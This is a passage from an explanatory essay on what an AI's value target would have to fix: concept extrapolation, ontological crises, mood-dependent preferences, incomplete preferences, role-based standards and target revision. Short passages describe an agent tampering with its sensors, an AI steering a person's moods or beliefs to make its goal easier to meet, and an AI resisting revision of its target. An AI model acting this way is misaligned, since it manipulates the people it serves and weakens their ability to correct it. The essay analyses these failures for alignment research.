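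### Reasons to doubt that values are so fragile

One hopeful reply is that selfish wants saturate. Once people have enough comfort and status, they might use further resources for things that others value too. Carlsmith considers this a convenient hypothesis that still needs evidence. He adds that if saturation makes people's values less fragile, designers might be able to make an AI's values saturate as well.

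Some concern for other people would also help. Suppose the value of resources spent on each person's wishes grows logarithmically, and someone gives another person's wishes a tenth as much weight as their own. They would give the other person about 9% of the resources. If a superintelligent AI had created enormous wealth, 9% could be far more than anybody has today. This reassures people whose wants are modest, but not those who think each additional unit of resources matters as much as the one before.

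The AI could also optimise less intensely. If its task were to get the man at least five hours of exercise a week, it would have no reason to aim for ten. But someone has to choose the threshold, and the AI might still take extreme measures to make certain of reaching it.

Carlsmith guesses that many people, given this much power, would create futures far better than a universe full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless outcome, but he has not tested this. He is also wary of judging people by how they would act as all-powerful dictators, because society has never relied on everyone having the same utility function. Laws, checks and balances, and limits on individual power mean that we seldom have to find out what other people would do with total power. An AI that maximised one person's utility function without restriction would remove those limits.

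A balance of power does not guarantee a good result either, since several AIs could share power while none of them cared about people. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected to a stronger claim, that adding powerful beings with different values always makes things worse for us. Population growth also adds people with different values, yet the reader doubted that even a selfish person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The comparison seems fair for beings that trade and cooperate with us, but it doesn't apply if one of them can ignore everyone else.

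### When concepts stop applying

So far, the target's terms have had clear meanings. "An hour of exercise", for example, means the same thing however many hours there are. Many of the concepts people use to express their values are less stable. In *Web of connotations*, Armstrong gives the example of "natural". An oak tree is natural and an aircraft carrier isn't. A genetically engineered cow is not natural, one produced by selective breeding arguably is, and one produced by natural selection certainly is, even if all three cows are identical. If humans deliberately arranged the conditions under which natural selection produced the cow, it is unclear whether the cow would be natural. An AI that had to keep a landscape natural could exploit this ambiguity by arranging for evolution to produce almost anything.

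Armstrong distinguishes two ways of extending such a concept. A narrow extension reduces it to one principle, for example by defining a good AI as one that maximises everyone's total well-being. A broad extension tries to keep everything that normally goes with being good, such as loyalty, kindness and honesty. You could safely leave an elderly relative with an AI that was good in the broad sense, but one that was good in the narrow sense might quickly kill the relative if this benefited others enough. Armstrong thinks the broad version is much harder to write but gives people a better idea of what the AI will do.

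A more basic difficulty arises when the AI replaces its whole description of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent uses classical physics, which defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that has no clearly defined atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. Designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, but the agent might then tamper with its sensors instead of changing the world.

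De Blanc's solution is to translate the utility function. For each state s of the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state t of the old one, and then:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), with the sum taken over all old states t.

To find φ, a program searches for maps in both directions that let each model stand in for the other. It translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and checks it against the original model's prediction. It also compares what the agent would see in each model. The best maps have the smallest total mismatch.

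He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. The agent wants to stand at the right-hand end, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The program's best map matched the two ends correctly, so the new utility function gave 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would expect.

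The map split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third positions. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second position, the formula would have given the middle position a utility of about 0.5. Neither model shows that standing in the middle is half as good as standing in the second position. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes.

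People also care about things they infer but never observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. One world has a genocide in a distant country that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks the worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide. The AI would already have to know that this difference matters in order to point it out.

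The thing a person values may exist only in their model of the world. For example, a woman tends her grandmother's grave to please her grandmother's spirit. If the AI's more accurate model contains no spirits, the AI could conclude that the grave doesn't matter, that she values the ritual itself, or that she wants people to remember her grandmother.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* defines a value as a pairing of each outcome with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. Under this definition, people can value things they have never thought about. But the person in Wentworth's example would judge the first world differently after seeing pictures of its cities than after visiting the site of the genocide, so the definition needs a rule for which encounter counts.

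### Concepts that survive a change of model

Some concepts do carry over between models. *Natural Latents* (2025) proves that two conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a concept translates between two models that make the same predictions. The first is that once we know the concept's value, learning about one part of the world doesn't help us predict another. The second is that we can work out the value from any one of those parts alone. The temperature of a well-stirred bath is a rough example. We can measure it in a cup of water from either end, and once we know it, the other details of one cup don't help us predict those of the other.

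This is encouraging for simple preferences, such as wanting a warm bath. It is much less clear that "dignity" or "natural" meets the conditions, and the paper leaves it to the agents to match words to such concepts. Even temperature is not entirely straightforward. Armstrong pointed out in his interview with AXRP that our everyday idea of heat has developed into two modern concepts, the physical quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. A feverish person who wants to be warmer cares about the feeling.

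*The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that AI can itself change what value words mean. When millions of people write with AI, for example, honesty may require saying who or what wrote a text, a question that hardly arose before. It argues that retraining on new judgements can't fix this, because people would express those judgements in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since people revise their vocabulary and invent new terms, and later judgements can reflect this. But it is a serious argument against a utility function fixed before the change.

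### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's remedy is concept extrapolation, in which an AI extends its concepts as its model of the world changes. When features that used to occur together no longer do, the AI lists different ways of extending its goal. It can then ask people which one they meant, or choose a compromise.

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, began with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and the others have "sad", so an AI could learn to recognise either the expression or the word. In later pictures the two no longer match, and the test is whether the AI produces both interpretations as candidates. Armstrong reported in 2022 that his team could get an AI to do this with fairly standard training methods, and thought that these would also work for the video game CoinRun. In that game, agents trained on levels with a coin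 at the far right learned to run to the right, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it.

An even simpler task showed where the candidates come from. Each image contains one handwritten digit above another, either both 0 or both 1. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but any curve of either digit would distinguish the images equally well. Which features the AI should treat as separate depends on the new, unlabelled images it sees. If many of them have a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits.

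These tests show that an AI can find an ambiguity that its designers would recognise immediately. They are weak evidence about the hard cases because, as Armstrong acknowledges, limiting the faces to two candidates reflects a human judgement about which features matter. Designers would have no unlabelled examples from a future that nobody has seen, and no clear idea of the right candidates.

When asking doesn't settle the matter, Armstrong suggests a conservative mixture, for example maximising the sum of the logarithms of the candidate reward functions. Suppose an AI can't tell whether its goal is happy people or videos of happy people, and each reward is proportional to the resources spent on it. With ten units of resources, the AI maximises the sum by spending five on each. Half the resources go to useless videos, but the other half still go to making people happy.

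The benefit shrinks as the list grows. With 100 candidates that each need separate resources, the right one gets only 1% of the total. If the right one isn't on the list, it may get nothing, which is the same problem as Hadfield-Menell's missing attribute.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised a different problem. Almost every day, the blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, is longer than ever before. Everything an AI has learned about a person is therefore consistent with their wanting a high bank balance until the blockchain reaches a certain new length, and a low balance after that. No mixture of these two goals is useful. Armstrong answered that an AI should ignore such reversals unless the person's preferences or behaviour suggest one. He agreed that people use their own judgement about which changes are relevant, and described the mixture as a placeholder for a better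 method.

Armstrong believes extrapolation can often find the intended goal, because "make these people happy" fits videos of happy people far better than a goal about stock prices. He has not proved this, and says no theory shows that the approach must succeed or must fail.

Armstrong's favourite historical example of a concept that extended well is the principle that all men are created equal, which eventually helped to justify votes for women, although the men who wrote it had not intended that. He also notes that we judge whether a concept has extended well using our values, which have to be extended too. Most people today would call votes for women a faithful extension of the principle, but many signers of the Declaration of Independence might have called it a mistake.

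## What a specification of the target would have to fix

Whether votes for women faithfully extended the principle that all men are created equal depends on who judges and when. Designers face the same questions when they define what a single person wants. In *Indirect decision theory*, Arbital suggests that the utility of a world is how good the person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Before an AI could use this one-line definition, the designers would have to decide, among other things, which version of the person reflects, what that version learns first and how to put the question.

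### Seven choices

The table compares four proposals on seven of these choices: Armstrong's procedure for combining the preferences in a person's mental models, Christiano's 2012 definition, which uses an emulated person, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as Arbital describes it but applied to one person, and the assistance game, in which a robot learns a person's preferences while helping that person.

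| Choice | Armstrong's procedure | Christiano's 2012 definition | Single-person CEV | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment or period | One moment, or a short period around it | The moment of the brain recording, plus unlimited time to think | The present person, extrapolated | The whole game, during which preferences stay fixed |
| States and roles | All those in the person's mental models, with less weight on unfamiliar situations | One emulated person in surroundings they control | A self with more self-knowledge and self-control | All of them, as evidence about one set of preferences |
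| How to ask | Short hypothetical questions | One request for a number | No questions, because the AI predicts the answers | Open, since an answer is just another action |
| Beliefs to correct | False factual beliefs | Whatever the emulated person finds out | Any that the AI knows to be false | Only errors that the model of the human includes |
| Concepts for describing outcomes | The person's own, with their usual connotations | The emulated person's | Open | The designers' |
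| Conflicts | Weights, adjusted by meta-preferences | The emulated person decides | In one version, a parliament of extrapolated selves | Assumed to be settled already |
| Later revision | Fixed once built | Fixed | Only if the extrapolated self would want it | The AI updates its estimate, but the preferences stay the same |

Several entries leave a choice to somebody else, such as the emulated person, but the designers still have to choose that person. Even the length of the period involves a trade-off. Armstrong notes that a short period gives too much weight to passing urges, while a long one leaves more room for the person's values to drift or for someone to manipulate them.

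### Four ways to treat context

Suppose a friend has given away a woman's secret. She can forgive him, or punish him by telling everyone what he did. When she is calm, forgiving scores 10 and punishing scores 4. When she is angry, forgiving scores 2 and punishing scores 9.

The designers could make her mood an input to the function, so that the AI forgives on her behalf when she is calm and punishes when she is angry. This keeps all the information, but she has to live with each choice in both moods. If the AI ruins the friend's reputation on Tuesday, the reputation will still be ruined when she calms down on Wednesday.

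Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that using context as an input can also give the AI a reason to control that context, much as Bob's AI had a reason to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The highest available score is 10 when the woman is calm and 9 when she is angry, so the AI gains by keeping her calm. But if the designers had recorded her angry scores on a scale twice as large, punishing would score 18, and the AI would gain by keeping her angry.

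Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving such an AI preferences that are complete only locally. It would rank outcomes that involve the same sequence of contexts, such as calm on Monday and angry on Tuesday, but have no preference between outcomes with different sequences. It would then have no steady tendency to push her towards either mood. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this in large systems. The proposal would also give the AI no reason to help her calm down, even if she would welcome the help.

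Another approach is to privilege one context. Proposals that rely on an idealised self privilege a context the person has never been in. Most people would probably choose the calm context, but calm people aren't always better judges of what matters to them. Someone who has put up with bad treatment for years may only recognise it when she gets angry.

The designers could instead average over her moods. If w is the weight on being calm, then:

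forgiving = 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

punishing = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Forgiving scores higher than punishing if w is greater than 7/13, or about 0.54. If we double the angry scores, forgiving scores 4 + 6w and punishing scores 18 − 14w, so forgiving scores higher only if w is greater than 0.70.

| Weight on calm | Forgiving | Punishing | Forgiving, angry scores doubled | Punishing, angry scores doubled |
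|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.75 | 8.0 | 5.25 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

At a weight of 0.6, the AI forgives the friend on one scale and punishes him on the other, although both scales fit every choice she makes in either mood. Her choices between gambles while angry would show the relative sizes of the gaps between her angry scores, but not how large those gaps are compared with the gaps between her calm scores.

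The weight could depend on how much time she spends in each mood. If she is calm 95% of the time, forgiving wins on both scales. But she may be angry most of the time she is thinking about this friend, and then punishing might win. An AI that could affect her moods could also change the weight.

The designers could settle the scale by stretching the scores in each mood to run from 0 to 1. With only these two options, forgiving wins if w is greater than 0.5. A third option might be quietly ending the friendship, which scores 0 when she is calm and 5 when she is angry, before stretching. It is never her favourite, but it widens the range of her calm scores, so the stretched gap between forgiving and punishing when she is calm shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Forgiving now wins only if w is greater than 0.625. If w is 0.6, adding an option the AI would never choose makes it switch from forgiving to punishing.

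The remaining treatment keeps a range of functions and acts only where they agree. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, imagines an AI with several reward models that weight its objectives slightly differently. If they all rank the same option highest, the AI prefers it. If they disagree, the AI treats the choice as hard. With the original scores, models whose weights on calm run from 0.6 to 0.8 all rank forgiving highest. If the range starts at 0.5, they disagree. The designers therefore don't need an exact weight, but they have to decide which weights are reasonable.

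They could also keep the calm and angry functions separate and have the AI prefer one option to another only when both functions score it higher. The scale of the scores then wouldn't matter, because doubling her angry scores doesn't change their order. But the AI couldn't choose between forgiving and punishing. It could only reject options that are worse than some alternative in both moods, such as punishing the friend and also losing her job over it. ParetoUD, the rule that Carroll and colleagues propose for people whose preferences change, has a similar drawback, since it often permits only inaction. That drawback is acceptable for drastic or permanent actions, but serious for everyday help.

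### When the person has no preference

Sometimes the functions disagree because the person has no preference for the AI to find. Wang illustrates this with a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. He found neither option better. If he had considered them exactly equal, any small improvement to one would have made him prefer it. But he could learn that he would be slightly more useful in the fight than he had thought, and still be undecided. Philosophers call this the small improvement test. Someone who is still undecided after the improvement has incomplete preferences, meaning that they neither prefer one option nor consider the two equal.

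An AI can't detect these gaps just by watching what people do. Wang gives the example of someone who visits Lisbon rather than Barcelona. This person may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have been undecided at first and formed a preference by thinking about it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how people choose when researchers make them pick between options that are each better in one respect. In the model, a person has two utility functions and combines them with a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next. Suppose Lisbon is cheaper, Barcelona has better architecture, and the two advantages are the same size. The person picks Lisbon whenever cost gets more than half the weight. If the weight on cost averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05,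 they will pick Lisbon about 84% of the time. If Lisbon were better in both respects, they would pick it every time.

An AI that assumes a single utility function will treat the other 16% of choices as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if such an AI is also certain about the person's utilities, it will never leave a decision to that person. They recommend letting people answer that they can't compare two options, and learning several utility functions for each person. The AI would then rank one option above another only if it is better overall by a rule that respects all of those functions. Wang doubts that people could reliably report that they can't compare two options, because many would find it hard to distinguish "I can't compare them" from "I'm not sure" or "I don't mind".

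A gap in someone's preferences need not make them easy to exploit. Suppose a person has a holiday in Lisbon with free breakfast, and can't rank Barcelona against Lisbon, with or without the breakfast. They might swap their holiday for Barcelona, and then for Lisbon without breakfast, which is worse than what they started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a solution by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which is never to accept an option worse than one you have already turned down. The person would then stay with Barcelona. An observer who saw only the second offer might wrongly conclude that they preferred Barcelona to Lisbon without breakfast.

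The AI still has to do something when it reaches a gap. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, lists several possibilities:

- do nothing
- ask a human
- choose at random
- search harder for an option that is clearly better
- treat the options as equally good
- if the AI is capable enough, do research that might break the tie

Eckersley considers none of these ideal, and the best one depends on the choice. A coin toss is fine for Lisbon and Barcelona but seems wrong for Sartre's student. Asking works when there is time, but Wang notes that a self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice back to the driver. For an important decision that can wait, the AI could first look for an option that avoids the conflict, and then ask. Its question might lead the person to form a preference they didn't have before. That isn't a problem if the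 person does the thinking, but the AI's wording could influence the result.

Gaps can also help with preferences that run in a circle, but one gap is not enough. Suppose the buyer prefers car B to A, C to B, and A to C. If the AI accepts the first two preferences, transitivity implies that C is better than A, so the AI can't leave that comparison open. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons must be uncertain in circles that arise from conflicting ethical principles, and the proof also applies to the cars. The AI would have to drop two of the buyer's three stated preferences, and the circle doesn't indicate which two.

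### The case against a preference target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these difficulties come from choosing the wrong kind of target. They call the usual approach "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
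3. An AI is aligned with one person if it maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. An AI is aligned with several people if it maximises the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

Against the first thesis, they argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, which a utility function leaves out. Two people may both prefer the first of two films, one person because it is funnier and the other because it is shorter. An AI that doesn't know their reasons can't predict what either would think of a third film. Gaps in people's preferences count against the second thesis. So does the fact that expected utility theory doesn't settle which basic preferences are acceptable, since a cruel person can satisfy all its conditions.

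The third thesis matters most for an AI that serves one person, but its meaning is unclear when that person's preferences conflict. Whether the woman's AI is aligned with her may depend on her mood. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people are usually willing to trade price against quality when they shop.

For anything broader, they propose that the people affected negotiate standards suited to the AI's role. They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Annotators comparing a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not which answer they would want for themselves, so their choices are evidence about a standard. A general-purpose AI would follow the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what a person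 wants, helps them think through hard choices without deciding for them, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people.

Under this ideal, it is fairly clear how the AI should respond to the betrayed secret. It could point out to the woman that she can't take back what she tells people, suggest waiting a day, and leave the decision to her, without needing to calculate a weight for each of her moods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that when someone wishes harm out of anger, a good assistant might dissuade them from acting against their "better nature". That seems right, but it favors what the person wants when calm over what they want when angry. The justification, however, now comes from a shared idea of good assistance, which other people can examine and dispute.

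### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Wang objects that the standards for a role can also conflict, with no correct way to weigh them. When a donor's liver becomes available, for example, offering it over a wider area helps the sickest patients, but the longer journey increases the risk to the organ. Allocating livers well involves both considerations, and the role of allocator doesn't determine how much weight each should get. This objection is strongest for an AI that has to act alone, because an assistant can describe the conflict to the person and let them decide, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend.

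*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a position paper listed as *Position* (2026), also rejects preferences as the target but questions whether negotiation is a safe replacement. People can have coherent preferences that seem legitimate locally but harm society, and if they negotiate the standards, they may endorse those preferences. The paper therefore argues for a minimum set of non-negotiable objectives, even though this would rule out many preferences people have. Somebody would have to choose those objectives, and people whose preferences were ruled out would have reason to question that authority.

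*Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that standards suited to a role may sometimes override preferences to support people's relationships and institutions, as well as to protect people from harm. The AI might then decline to help the woman punish her friend, even if she had thought it over calmly and still wanted to. A role-based target can therefore differ greatly from what the person wants, which is an advantage if that person is cruel but a problem if the standard is bad.

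The alternative still depends partly on context. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) notes that norms and judgements of appropriate behaviour can differ between groups, and that social science can clarify whose norms an AI follows but can't determine which norms should govern it. Judgements of what counts as helpful are also subject to the wording and order effects that experiments have found in other judgements. Roles can also overlap. An AI that helps the manager write feedback at work could follow the standard of candour, but once her brother joins the department, it has to decide whether she is writing as his manager, his sister or both.

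A role limits how much the designers have to specify. A standard for workplace feedback has to cover only workplace feedback, so a mistake in it is less likely to affect the rest of someone's life. The designers also don't need to know how the manager would rank every possible future. This advantage shrinks as the role grows. If a superintelligent AI were everyone's assistant in everything, people would have to extend the concept of "good assistance" to situations no assistant has ever faced, just as they would have to extend "natural" or "dignity".

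### Fixing the target or leaving it open

Standards and preferences change, so the designers also have to decide whether the target can change with them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods fix the target when developers collect the data, so the AI keeps following that target while its users and the world change.

Retraining the AI from time to time might not help. Carroll and colleagues point out that if an AI has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he may ask it to carry on.

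Allowing revision can mean updating the estimate of the person's preferences or replacing the target itself. The robot in an assistance game does only the first. This corrects its mistakes about the person, but doesn't cover the case where it was right and the person then changed. For that, the designers need a rule for replacing the target, including who may replace it, when, and on what evidence.

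An AI may have a reason to resist such a change. Suppose its current plan scores 10 on the present target, and it expects that what it would do after a revision would score only 4 on that same target. It gains 6 by preventing the revision. If it will instead be scored on the new target, it has a reason to steer the person towards one that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when problems of this kind arise for AIs that learn their values, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids them. One way to make the AI in this example indifferent would be to credit it with the missing 6 whenever the person revises the target. It would then have no reason to prevent the revision or to protect the person's ability to make one.

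Leaving the target open at all times also has a drawback, because a person can then undo instructions meant to restrain her. Alice asked her AI to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, but she could cancel that instruction on the evening she wants a burger. If she could never revise the target, though, she would be stuck with the instruction after her health recovers. A compromise would be to let any change take effect after two weeks if she still wants it. A passing craving would then be less likely to change the target, though two weeks might also be long enough for a persuasive AI to change her mind.

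The designers could fix the procedure for revising the target and leave the weights open. They would still have to limit what the AI does before a revision, because a revision can't undo everything. If the AI tells everyone what the woman's friend did, the friendship may be over even if the woman changes the AI's target the next morning.
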